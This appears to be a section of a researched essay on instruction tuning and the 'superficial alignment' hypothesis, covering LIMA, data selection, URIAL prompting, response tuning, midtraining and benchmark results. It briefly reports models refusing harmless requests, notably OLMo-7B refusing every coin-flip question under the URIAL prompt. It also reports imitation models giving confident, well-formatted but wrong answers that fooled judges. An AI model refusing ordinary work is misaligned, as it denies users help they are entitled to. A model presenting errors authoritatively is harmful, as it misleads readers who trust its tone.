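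These votes partly replaced the rankings that contractors made for InstructGPT, since LIMA used the preferences of Stack Exchange users to decide which answers to train on. So LIMA did without a reward model but still benefited from many human judgements. These judgements were free and reusable, which is the advantage Christiano saw in demonstrations.

The free material didn't cover everything, so the researchers wrote 200 examples themselves. They describe writing varied prompts and rich answers in a uniform style as laborious, and their main reservation about the method is that the mental effort is "significant and difficult to scale up". They also found LIMA less robust than commercial products, because an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often lead to a weak answer.

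### Has careful selection held up?

LIMA encouraged researchers to look for ways to automate the curation. A typical method starts with a large, mixed pool of instruction data, scores every example and keeps the best few thousand. One method uses GPT-3.5 to grade each example from 1 to 5. Another measures how much an instruction helps a model predict its answer.

The papers that introduce these methods tend to report good results. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), models trained on a selected 10% of the data beat those trained on all of it in nearly every evaluation. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports that training on 10,000 selected examples worked better than training on a full pool, especially when the pool was noisy. However, its advantage over the best rival method was only about 1% to 3%.

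A subset can beat the full pool simply because the pool is repetitive, so a fairer test of a selection method is to compare its subset with a random one of the same size. Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, made that comparison in more than 60 set-ups with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and found that no method consistently beat random selection. The ranking of the methods changed with the dataset, the number of examples and the benchmark. On one benchmark, which tests whether a model can recognise a response that follows instructions, training on the full dataset beat both selected and random subsets.

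Selecting examples could also cost more than it saved. Diddee and Ippolito spent about $16 on rented computing to train on all 52,000 Alpaca examples, while one of the selection methods cost $111 just to choose the examples.

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with a more realistic pool of 5.8 million examples. When they selected 326,000 examples to serve seven benchmarks at once, most methods did worse than a random sample balanced across sources. The best method, RDS+, selects examples that resemble sample questions from the target tasks. With 6% of the pool, it came within 0.1 points of the average score from training on everything. It also beat a human-curated mixture of the same size, 50.9 to 49.5, which suggests that a program can do some of the curating. But someone still has to know what the model will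 be used for, because the advantage of RDS+ over random selection nearly disappeared when the sample questions came from ordinary chatbot conversations.

The evidence is mixed. In *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), random subsets of Alpaca always did worse than the full dataset, while the subset chosen by the paper's own method did better. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*. They selected 500 to 10,000 examples for particular tasks and found that selection methods often helped when the number of examples was small, but as it grew, random subsets increasingly matched or beat many popular methods. This makes sense, since a random sample of 500 can easily miss something important that a sample of 10,000 will include.

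LIMA claimed both that a small dataset is enough and that its examples have to be carefully chosen, and these claims seem worth separating. If a random subset often does as well as a selected one, careful choice matters less than LIMA implied, at least when a program does the choosing. That result slightly supports using small datasets. It also leaves LIMA's own curation largely untested, because the researchers wrote new examples and picked good websites rather than sifting an existing pool.

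The claim about size has largely held up for general chat. *PiKa* (2025) describes a set of 30,000 difficult synthetic examples. A Llama 3 base model trained on them beat Meta's official assistant version, which had used more than 10 million examples, on two widely used chat benchmarks. However, the PiKa set is 30 times the size of LIMA's, and people didn't write it.

Developers generally still use far more than LIMA's 1,000 examples. According to Ivison and colleagues, the instruction datasets behind well-known models range from 300,000 examples to several million. One reason is that more data can help. In their tests, RDS+ did better with over a million examples than with 326,000 on a set of benchmarks that included mathematics, coding and factual knowledge.

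Researchers also haven't settled what makes an example good. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared four simple measures and found that the best predictor of an example's value was the length of its response relative to its prompt. Models learn mainly from the response, so a long passage followed by a one-letter answer gives them little to learn from. LIMA's data fits this pattern overall, with about nine tokens of response for every token of prompt. But in the variety experiment, wikiHow, with a ratio of about 150 to 1, did worse than Stack Exchange, with a ratio of less than 5 to 1. Necula and colleagues also relied largely on perplexity, which Zhou's team had found got worse as LIMA's answers got better.

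## Can a base model follow instructions with no fine-tuning at all?

LIMA needed only 1,000 examples, but it still used them to change the base model's weights. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared the tokens chosen by base models and their tuned versions, and found that they mostly matched. This led them to try URIAL, a method that puts three example answers in a base model's prompt and leaves its weights unchanged. On their tests, URIAL sometimes did slightly better than the official assistant version of the same model.

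### Comparing two models token by token

To compare the two models, Lin and colleagues first have the tuned model answer a question by choosing its most likely token at every step. Then, at each position in the answer, they give the base model the question and the answer so far, and check how highly it ranks the token that the tuned model chose next. The position is unshifted if that token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

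One of their questions asks who created the Superman cartoon character. The tuned model thanks the user for asking, names Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, and gets as far as "two American comic book". The models then give these probabilities for the next token:

| Next token | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| writers | 58.2% | 45.4% |
| cre (probably the start of "creators") | 16.4% | 3.3% |
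| artists | 13.2% | 48.4% |

The tuned model narrowly prefers "artists". This is the base model's third choice, so the position is marginal.

For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions across 1,000 questions were unshifted and 14.5% were marginal. The remaining 7.8% were shifted, which is about 16 tokens in a 200-token answer. Two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models gave similar results.

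The shifted tokens were mostly words that set the tone or structure of an answer, such as "Thank", "Here", "However" and the "1" that opens a numbered list. Words for warnings and refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot", also shifted often. The factual content was mostly in tokens that had not shifted. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on.

One would expect this if tuning mainly changes style. But at every position the base model was continuing text by the tuned model, which had already thanked the user and begun to answer, so the 77.7% doesn't measure how much of the answer the base model would have written by itself.

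### Why a few tokens can redirect an answer

A language model generates each token based on all the earlier ones, so changing a word near the start can change the kind of document it produces. Given only a question, a base model may continue with more questions, as GPT-3 did when asked about the moon landing. If the question is followed by "Thank you for asking! The", an answer is much more likely to come next, and Lin and colleagues report that untuned models can then answer fluently.

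Two models that agree on 77.7% of tokens would still soon produce different text. If each position were independent, the chance of agreeing on ten tokens in a row would be 0.777^10, or about 8%. Positions aren't independent, but disagreement is most common early on, so an early split is probably even more likely than this estimate implies.

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) turned this into a method for combining two models. A large base model writes the answer, but wherever its top choice has a probability below 30% or 40%, a small tuned model supplies the next word. One problem asks how many slices of apple three siblings eat in total if Doxa eats one, her sister eats one more than Doxa, and her brother eats one more than the sister. Llama-2-70B by itself adds 1 + 1 + 1, gets 3, and starts to repeat the question. With occasional words from the 7-billion-parameter chat model, it works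 through the problem step by step and gets the correct answer, 6.

On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, the base model Llama-2-70B scored 10.0% alone and the small chat model scored 25.5%. Together they scored 46.2%, close to the official 70-billion-parameter chat model's 48.5%, although the small model usually supplied only about a tenth of the tokens. The 10.0% may understate what the base model could do. Fei and colleagues took the last number in each response as its answer, so a base model that solved a problem and then began another could be marked wrong. Some of the gain may therefore come from stopping after the first problem.

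In pairings of a tuned model with a base model, using a larger base model helped a lot, but using a larger tuned model made little difference. This supports the view that most of the ability comes from pretraining.

However, a change that affects few tokens isn't necessarily simple. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a weak chess engine that agrees with a strong one on 95% of moves. Working out which moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated.

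Training that changes few tokens may still teach more than style. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This training makes the models more accurate but substantially shifts only a small fraction of the token distributions.

### Three examples in a prompt

URIAL relies on in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. The prompt starts with a general description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, adapted from the one Meta suggests for Llama-2's chat models. Three sample questions and answers follow. One user asks about types of renewable energy, another wants to play a detective who must get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and a third asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole some money.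 The assistant declines the third request, offers some sympathy and suggests talking to someone trustworthy.

The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and never changes. The user's question goes after it, and the base model continues the document by writing the next answer.

Lin and colleagues tested this on 1,000 prompts. GPT-4 gave the answers to 800 ordinary prompts scores from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the answers to 200 hostile prompts for safety. The table gives the average over all six qualities.

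| Base model | Question only | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

URIAL scores much higher than the bare question and close to the tuned versions. GPT-4 itself scored 4.80, so there was little room at the top of the scale. When people compared answers to 100 of the prompts, they called 71% of the Mistral pairs and 75% of the Llama-2-70B pairs ties, and preferred URIAL in about two-thirds of the remaining cases. A base model with URIAL therefore seems about as good as its tuned version, at least for the two stronger base models.

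The wording of the three examples mattered more than their subject. Lin and colleagues also tried filling the prompt with the examples most similar to each new question, drawn from 800,000 instruction-response pairs. Llama-2-7B scored 3.72 with this method, well below its 4.33 with URIAL. Three different styled examples worked about as well as the original three with Mistral-7B, and Llama-2-70B scored 4.62 with only one example.

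The untuned model sometimes gave the better answer. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly answered that it was now Meta Platforms, while the official tuned version answered that the name had not changed. Lin and colleagues suggest that tuning can make a model lose knowledge, though they also say that tuning may still be necessary for mathematics, coding and agents.

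Making a good assistant this way still relies on more human effort than writing three examples, because Lin and colleagues modelled the examples' style on ChatGPT and GPT-4. They had noticed that those models' answers were better structured, more engaging and more polite than plain ones. Each example answer therefore opens by engaging with the request, and the two that don't refuse set out numbered points and end by offering more help. The researchers suppose that ChatGPT favours lists because OpenAI trained its reward model on a great deal of human feedback.

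So the prompt contains a very short summary of what earlier human feedback had taught OpenAI's models. LIMA drew on human judgement in a similar way, through Stack Exchange users' votes. A lab in 2019 could have written the same 671 words but would have had to guess that people would like them. The evaluation also relied mainly on GPT-4 as the judge, which may well favour answers that resemble its own.

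### A harder test

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with more base models. It used MT-Bench, an established test in which GPT-4 scores a model's answers to a question and a follow-up, each from 1 to 10. The table shows five of the paper's nine pairs.

| Base model | URIAL, first turn | Tuned, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Tuned, second turn |
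|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL's average over both turns was lower than the official tuned model's in all nine pairs. On the first turn, URIAL scored higher with only two base models, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, the same two with which Lin and colleagues had beaten the tuned versions. With the GPT-4 base model, which OpenAI made available to the researchers, URIAL averaged 6.50, while the tuned GPT-4 averaged 8.99.

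Lin and colleagues had suggested that tuning matters less when the base model is strong. These results suggest the opposite, since the gap between the base and tuned versions was about 0.1 points for Llama-2-70B and more than 2 for Llama-3-70B and GPT-4. But the tuned versions of the newer models also had better post-training, which may explain the wider gap more than the strength of the base models does.

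Most of GPT-4's gap came from the second turn. URIAL's three examples include no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues extended each to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, and three more two-turn examples raised it to 6.71. The tuned version was still a point ahead. LIMA's researchers had fixed much the same problem with 30 conversations.

Some of URIAL's success also came from decoding settings, which control how a program picks tokens from a model's probabilities. Lin and colleagues used a temperature of 0, at which the program always picks the most likely token, and a penalty for repeating tokens. With similar settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn of MT-Bench with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL, so the three examples added only about 0.4 points.

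This also shows a limitation of the token analysis, which compares the ranks of tokens but not their probabilities. Suppose both models rank the same token first, but the base model gives it a probability of 40% and the tuned model 95%. The position counts as unshifted, and at a temperature of 0 both models choose that token. At a temperature of 1, the base model chooses a different one 60% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found that the tuned model did well at almost any setting, so tuning apparently makes good answers more reliable even where it doesn't change the first choice.

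URIAL's prompt doesn't help every model. When Fei and colleagues tested it on 11 standard benchmarks, it raised Llama-2-70B's average score from 33.8 to 47.6 but lowered that of OLMo-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, from 28.9 to 16.2. With the prompt, OLMo-7B started refusing harmless questions, including every one in a set about coin flips.

### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples

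Three examples help, and recent models can read prompts long enough to hold 300, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether adding more would help further. They took the extra examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 generated by a pipeline built on GPT-4-Turbo. First-turn scores rose until the prompt held somewhere between 10 and 30 examples, then levelled off. Llama-3.1-8B got slightly worse with more than 100.

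Choosing the examples carefully worked better than adding more. The team tried 100 candidates as a fourth example and kept one of the best, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61. Adding a fifth and sixth example raised the score to 7.81, still below the tuned version's 8.27. These scores are somewhat inflated because the team had used MT-Bench to choose the examples. On a separate benchmark, all six examples raised the model's win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its answer, only from 7.3% to 8.2%.

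The official tuned models were trained on far more data than any prompt could hold, so the team also ran a fairer comparison. They either put SkillMix examples in the base model's prompt or fine-tuned it on the same examples.

For Mistral-7B-v0.2, fine-tuning and prompting gave nearly the same first-turn scores with up to 50 examples. Beyond that, only fine-tuning kept improving. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match prompting's best result, which took only 20 or 30. Putting examples in the prompt is therefore a sensible choice when only a handful of good ones are available.

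The results differed on the second turn, where more examples improved the fine-tuned models' answers but made the prompted model's answers worse, eventually worse than the base model's without any examples. Every example in both conditions had a single turn. Zhao and colleagues think that a prompted model copies the style of the examples too closely, whereas fine-tuning seems to teach something that carries over to conversations.

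### Answers without questions

Zhao and colleagues also tested which part of an example matters by removing or scrambling parts of URIAL's three examples and measuring first-turn scores again.

| What the prompt contained | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |
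| Questions with one another's answers | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Questions with answers from unrelated subjects | 4.13 | 3.73 |

Prompting with three answers and no questions worked almost as well as prompting with full question-and-answer pairs. The models apparently needed to see only what answers look like, not how they relate to questions. But pairing answers with the wrong questions hurt performance noticeably, so the models did use the relationship when the prompt showed one. Including the questions also mattered more with six examples, where full pairs beat answers alone by 0.4 points for Mistral and 0.8 for Llama.

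Hewitt and colleagues at Stanford found the same thing in training. They deleted every instruction from LIMA's examples and fine-tuned base models on the responses alone, which they call response tuning. They then used an automatic judge that corrects for length to compare these models with models fine-tuned on the complete examples. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time. Against Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on the complete examples, the response-tuned version won 43.3% of the time and the base model won 2.4%.

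Fewer than 10% of LIMA's responses began by restating the question, and removing the restatements made almost no difference, so the results probably didn't depend on responses revealing their instructions in this way.

Their explanation is that a base model can already match instructions with responses. They tested this by checking whether a model gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than the response to some other instruction. Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time before tuning and 77.4% after instruction tuning, so tuning didn't improve the matching.

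A base model can give the right answer a higher probability than a wrong one and still rarely write it, because other kinds of text are even more likely. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that after the moon-landing prompt a base model gives a good explanation a probability of 1 in 1,000, a recipe for tiramisu 1 in 100,000, and a list of further questions 1 in 10. It is then 100 times as likely to write the questions as the explanation. Now suppose training makes everything that looks like an answer 1,000 times as likely compared with everything else. The explanation becomes ten times as likely as the questions and stays 100 times as likely as the recipe. It is now the most likely of the three, even though the training never showed the model which answer belonged to which prompt.

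### Poems, sums and three rules

On this account, a model would at least have to learn what good answers generally look like. Hewitt and colleagues tested that too by fine-tuning models on responses that would be wrong for nearly every request. The table shows how often each model beat a model fine-tuned on LIMA.

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
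| School maths problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only to write poems from titles could explain in prose how the US states got their names. The model trained on recipes began its answer to the same question with a hyphen, like the ingredient lists it had learned from, and then gave a fairly sensible account. The model trained on maths problems tended to end its answers with four hash signs and a number, whatever the subject. Only the model trained on chess answered almost everything in the form it had learned, as a game of chess.

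Finally, the team wrote three rules by hand instead of training the model. At each step, a program multiplies the base model's probability for every possible token by a factor from the rules, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

- The probability of ending the answer rises slowly as the answer gets longer.
- Fifteen tokens have their probabilities changed by fixed amounts. The program makes "I" and "should" much less likely, for example, because base models often used such words to refuse harmless requests.
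- Any token that has already appeared becomes less likely.

Llama-2-7B's win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4% with the three rules, even though none of them mentions instructions. Removing any one rule lowered it to between 10% and 16%. This partly answers the chess objection, because a fairly simple change was enough for rough instruction following.

The model was still a long way from a good assistant, with a win rate of 24% against a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. Of three sample answers in the paper, its authors judge only one, on the rules of kickball, to be really good. They conclude that instruction following is easy to stumble upon, which is a weaker claim than saying it is easy to do well.

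### Base models that have already seen instructions

All these results assume that the base model hasn't already been taught to follow instructions. This is becoming less true because developers now often add instruction data to pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues ran their main experiments on two models for this reason. Meta has not ruled out instruction data in Llama-2's pretraining, but the developers of the February 2024 version of OLMo-7B had not deliberately included any. Response tuning gave OLMo a win rate of 43.7%, almost the same as Llama-2's.

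This is probably the best evidence that the effect doesn't depend on deliberately added instruction data. Ordinary web pages contain many questions followed by answers, and a model can apparently learn the connection from those.

Newer base models are different. The Allen Institute's *Olmo 3* (2025) documents its training data in unusual detail. The first and longest stage of training covers about 6 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, and leaves out chat and task data. Even so, the developers chose the pages partly with a quality-scoring program, which they had trained to favour text resembling instruction data, chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. They then repeated the best pages up to seven times. The model is therefore trained on extra helpful explanations before any chat data.

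A second stage, called midtraining, adds 100 billion tokens before the base model is finished, and these include explicit instruction data. *Olmo 3* lists 1.1 billion tokens from Tülu 3, a collection made for instruction tuning, and 5 billion from FLAN, the converted public datasets used to train a model that OpenAI's labellers had liked less than InstructGPT. About 8.3 billion more are worked reasoning generated by other models. The Tülu portion alone has 1.45 million documents and roughly 1,500 times as much text as LIMA's training set.

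The developers say they included the instruction and reasoning data to prepare the model for post-training. In a test of one version of the mixture, adding this data also raised the average score on base-model benchmarks from 48.8 to 50.7, and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7.

The developers also tried keeping the markers that show where each message in a chat begins and ends. The resulting base models wrote the markers into their answers, which interfered with the scoring program so badly that the GSM8K score fell from 49% to zero. The developers then replaced the markers with blank lines between messages. Still, the failure shows that a base model can pick up the format of a chat during midtraining, and according to the superficial alignment hypothesis, format is what alignment teaches.

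Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model whose training went further in this direction. The last stage of its 11-trillion-token pretraining included instruction and reasoning datasets. Hugging Face then midtrained the model on 35 billion tokens of reasoning data formatted as chats, making four passes through the data. It began what it calls supervised fine-tuning only after these stages, on another 1.8 billion tokens.

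If a few examples turn a model with this kind of midtraining into a good assistant, they may be drawing on what it learned from millions of earlier examples. The result would still be useful to anyone who wants to adapt the model at low cost, but it would tell us little about how much instruction data the model needed in total. A fair count would include the midtraining data, much of which came from models that had already been post-trained.

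The claim that a model's abilities come from pretraining also becomes harder to test. When developers move a million instruction examples from post-training to an earlier stage, the claim gets closer to being true, even though the model has learned from the same examples. Experiments on recent base models therefore need either a documented training set or a comparison model trained without the instruction data. Among the original results, those on the older OLMo come closest to meeting this requirement. They support response tuning and a basic ability to follow instructions, but OLMo was also the model that URIAL's prompt made worse.

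## What do small instruction sets fail to teach?

Most of the evidence for small datasets comes from judges, human or model, who compared answers to open-ended requests. A judge can like a letter or a piece of advice without checking its accuracy. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) looked at tasks whose answers are either right or wrong, such as school mathematics. Scores on these tasks kept rising as the number of training examples grew past 1,000.

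They take the superficial alignment hypothesis to make three claims:

- A model learns all of its knowledge in pretraining.
- A small number of examples is enough to saturate performance on a task, so that more would add nothing.
- Post-training is largely about style and doesn't teach new capabilities.

Zhou's team was a little more careful, writing that models learn "almost entirely" in pretraining and that a small set is enough to tune a model well. That doesn't rule out a larger set working better, so evidence that more data keeps helping counts less against LIMA's own wording than against the stricter reading. The stricter reading isn't unfair, though, because LIMA also reported that 16 times as much data left its scores flat.

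### How scores grow with data

Raghavendra's team trained base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on sets that grew from 100 examples to about 10,000, with three passes through each set. The tasks were school maths, programming, instructions with checkable conditions (such as writing more than 400 words), and questions that take two steps to answer. For example, to name the government post held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*, a model first has to identify her as Shirley Temple.

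For every model and task, the score P roughly followed a power law in the number of examples D:

P = a × D^(1/b)

Here a is the fitted score after a single example, and a larger b means slower growth. Ten times as much data multiplies the score by 10^(1/b). For Llama-3-8B on the GSM8K maths problems, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, so each tenfold increase raises the score by about 35%. The curve gives 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500, the whole training set. The fit is decent, since the team measured 46.5% at 1,000 examples.

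Going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds about 12 percentage points, and the next 6,500 examples add another 14. The law can't hold indefinitely, since it predicts a perfect score at around 280,000 examples and more than 100% after that.

The table gives the fitted results for Llama-3-8B, calculated from the published coefficients.

| Task and training data | Score at 100 examples | Score at 1,000 examples | Gain from ten times the data |
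|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 36% | 48% | 35.1% |
| Two-step questions (SubQA) | 21% | 28% | 34.5% |
| Checkable instructions (Conifer) | 46% | 56% | 21.3% |
| Checkable instructions (Dolly) | 38% | 43% | 11.5% |
| Programming (StarCoder) | 33% | 36% | 10.3% |

How closely the data match the task seems to matter a good deal. Conifer and Dolly were evaluated on the same test, and the gain from Conifer was nearly twice as large. Conifer's prompts are full of conditions like the ones in the test, while Dolly's are ordinary questions, such as how to start running. The contrast between GSM8K and Dolly supports the idea that reasoning needs a lot of data and following instructions needs little, but programming, which is not a matter of style, improved most slowly of all.

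The base model mattered even more. According to the fitted curves, Llama-2-7B reaches only about 22% on school maths after all 7,500 examples, while Llama-3-8B is well above that after 100. One would expect this gap if most of the ability comes from pretraining.

The models might have seen the test problems in pretraining, so the team also tested them on GSM1k, a newer set of similar problems, and saw much the same growth.

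A harder problem is that larger sets also meant longer training. With three passes through each set and the team's choice of batch sizes, Llama-3-8B received 150 weight updates from 100 examples and about 1,400 from 7,500. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 26.1% on difficult maths and science questions after 16 passes through 400 long worked solutions, but only 10.6% after one pass through 6,400. Some of the apparent benefit of more examples may therefore come from more training, although Raghavendra's examples were much shorter.

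### When the judge prefers the wrong answer

The paper compares two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 examples of the task itself. The team measured how often each model was right, then had GPT-4o choose between their answers using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper.

| | Trained on LIMA's data | Trained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| School maths, correct | 14.7% | 46.5% |
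| School maths, preferred by GPT-4o | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Two-step questions, correct | 21% | 36% |
| Two-step questions, preferred by GPT-4o | 20% | 57% |

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems. The LIMA-trained model got about 194 of them right and the maths-trained model about 613, so the maths-trained model alone must have been right on at least 419. GPT-4o preferred the maths-trained model's answer on about three problems.

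Presentation probably explains the judge's preference. The maths-trained model had learned to write a chain of short sub-questions and calculations, then four hash signs and a number. A model trained on LIMA's data learns to answer like a helpful assistant, which evidently looked better to a judge that wasn't checking the arithmetic.

On the two-step questions, GPT-4o's preferences did agree with the answer key. So a win rate can track accuracy, but readers can't tell whether it does from the win rate alone. A win rate measures how much a judge likes the answers, which may be most of what matters for a letter or a poem.

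This weakens some of the evidence for small datasets more than the rest. LIMA's main comparison with GPT-4 and Bard used human judges and mostly everyday requests, so it still shows that people liked the answers. The experiment in which extra data made no difference is more affected, because it relied on ChatGPT's grades. When Lin's team tested URIAL, it did have GPT-4 score factual accuracy, but GPT-4 had to rely on its own knowledge.

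### Imitating ChatGPT

Human judges can make the same mistake. In the month that LIMA appeared, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested the popular idea that training an open model on ChatGPT's answers was a cheap way to copy it, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with up to 13 billion parameters on tens of thousands of conversations that people had posted online.

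At first, the quality of the copies surprised the team. About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated roughly 70% of the copies' answers as equal or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and general academic subjects, the copies were no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, for two sizes of LLaMA.

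| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT-written factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on a broad range of conversations made the models worse at answering factual questions, but 6,000 examples of the right type brought the larger model most of the way to ChatGPT's score. As with Conifer and Dolly, the models improved at what the data covered.

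The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, and the copy trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself, when asked again, used a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged that 57% of the base model's answers had an authoritative tone, compared with 99% of answers from the copy with the least training in that comparison. In one example, a copy explained the difference between two reinforcement learning algorithms in the same format as ChatGPT, with a list between an introduction and a summary, but got every point wrong.

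The crowd workers had little time and usually no expertise in the subject, so they could miss errors in a confident, well-organised answer. This is the competence problem from the early alignment plans, in an ordinary setting. More of the same judgements wouldn't have exposed the errors, since the ratings levelled off early as the team added data, while factual scores fell.

Gudibande and colleagues nevertheless agree with much of the superficial alignment hypothesis. They regard pretraining as the main source of a model's capabilities and fine-tuning as a lightweight way to get the model to draw on knowledge it already has. Using a larger base model improved their results much more than adding conversations did. They object to the belief that a good score from a judge means a model has caught up.

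### Format errors and reasoning errors

Raghavendra's team tried to separate style from ability more directly by sorting a model's mistakes. They collected every wrong answer Llama-3-8B gave before training and after training on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set, then asked GPT-4o to identify what was wrong with each. The errors were in format, reasoning or, for maths, arithmetic, and many answers had more than one kind.

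Format errors fell quickly and had largely settled after 100 examples, much as Solaiman and Dennison had found with GPT-3. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full set. Because the solutions were properly laid out after 100 examples, someone who only glanced at them might have thought the model needed no more training.

The paper also reports that the total number of mistakes correlates more closely with reasoning errors (an r² of 0.98 in maths) than with format errors (0.93). I would not put much weight on that, because there are only four points and both kinds of error fall as the data grow. The different shapes of the two declines are better evidence.

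### Teaching a model the news

To test the claim about knowledge, the team collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended, and wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each. The direct question might ask which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the two-step question would ask who that artist's father is. To answer the two-step question, a model needs a new fact (the artist is Miley Cyrus) and an old one (her father is Billy Ray Cyrus).

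The team tested the base model and a version first trained on two-step reasoning examples that contained no recent facts. It supplied the news either by fine-tuning or by placing the relevant event in the prompt.

| | Direct questions | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no news | 8% | 12% |
| Base model, fine-tuned on the news | 65% | 37% |
| Base model, news in the prompt | 49% | 34% |
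| Reasoning-trained model, no news | 32% | 27% |
| Reasoning-trained model, fine-tuned on the news | 81% | 55% |
| Reasoning-trained model, news in the prompt | 86% | 71% |

Fine-tuning can clearly add facts. Scores on the direct questions overstate how well it does so, because the team fine-tuned the model on those same questions, but scores on the two-step questions rose too. These results contradict the claim that a model learns all of its knowledge in pretraining. They barely weaken the claim that it learns its knowledge "almost entirely" in pretraining, since a hundred facts are very few compared with what a model learns from trillions of words.

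Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that training in reasoning helps a model absorb new knowledge. The evidence for this is much stronger when the news is in the prompt than when the model is fine-tuned on it. On two-step questions, fine-tuning added 25 points for the base model and 28 for the reasoning-trained one, so most of the reasoning-trained model's lead existed before fine-tuning. Putting the news in the prompt added 22 points for the base model and 44 for the reasoning-trained one. The earlier training seems to have taught the model to make better use of information in its prompt, which fits what Kirstain's team found with reading passages.

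Models fine-tuned on new facts still often misremembered the events, even after the reasoning training. Gudibande and colleagues warn that training a model on answers it has no basis for knowing may also teach it to guess, and *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites later studies in which adding new knowledge through fine-tuning made hallucination worse.

### Beyond 10,000 examples

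Raghavendra did this work while at Scale AI, where both of his co-authors were based. Scale AI sells human-made training data and had supplied some of InstructGPT's contractors, so it benefits if developers believe that more examples are worth buying. The experiments are easy to check because they used public datasets and models, but results from researchers without this financial interest are still useful.

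In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), at Harvard and other universities, pretrained their own 1-billion-parameter models, so they knew exactly what data each had been trained on. They then fine-tuned the models on between 50,000 and 400,000 maths examples. With a single pass through the data, maths scores kept rising up to 400,000 examples, though by less and less. Scores on other kinds of reasoning, such as logic and reading tables, fluctuated and sometimes fell.

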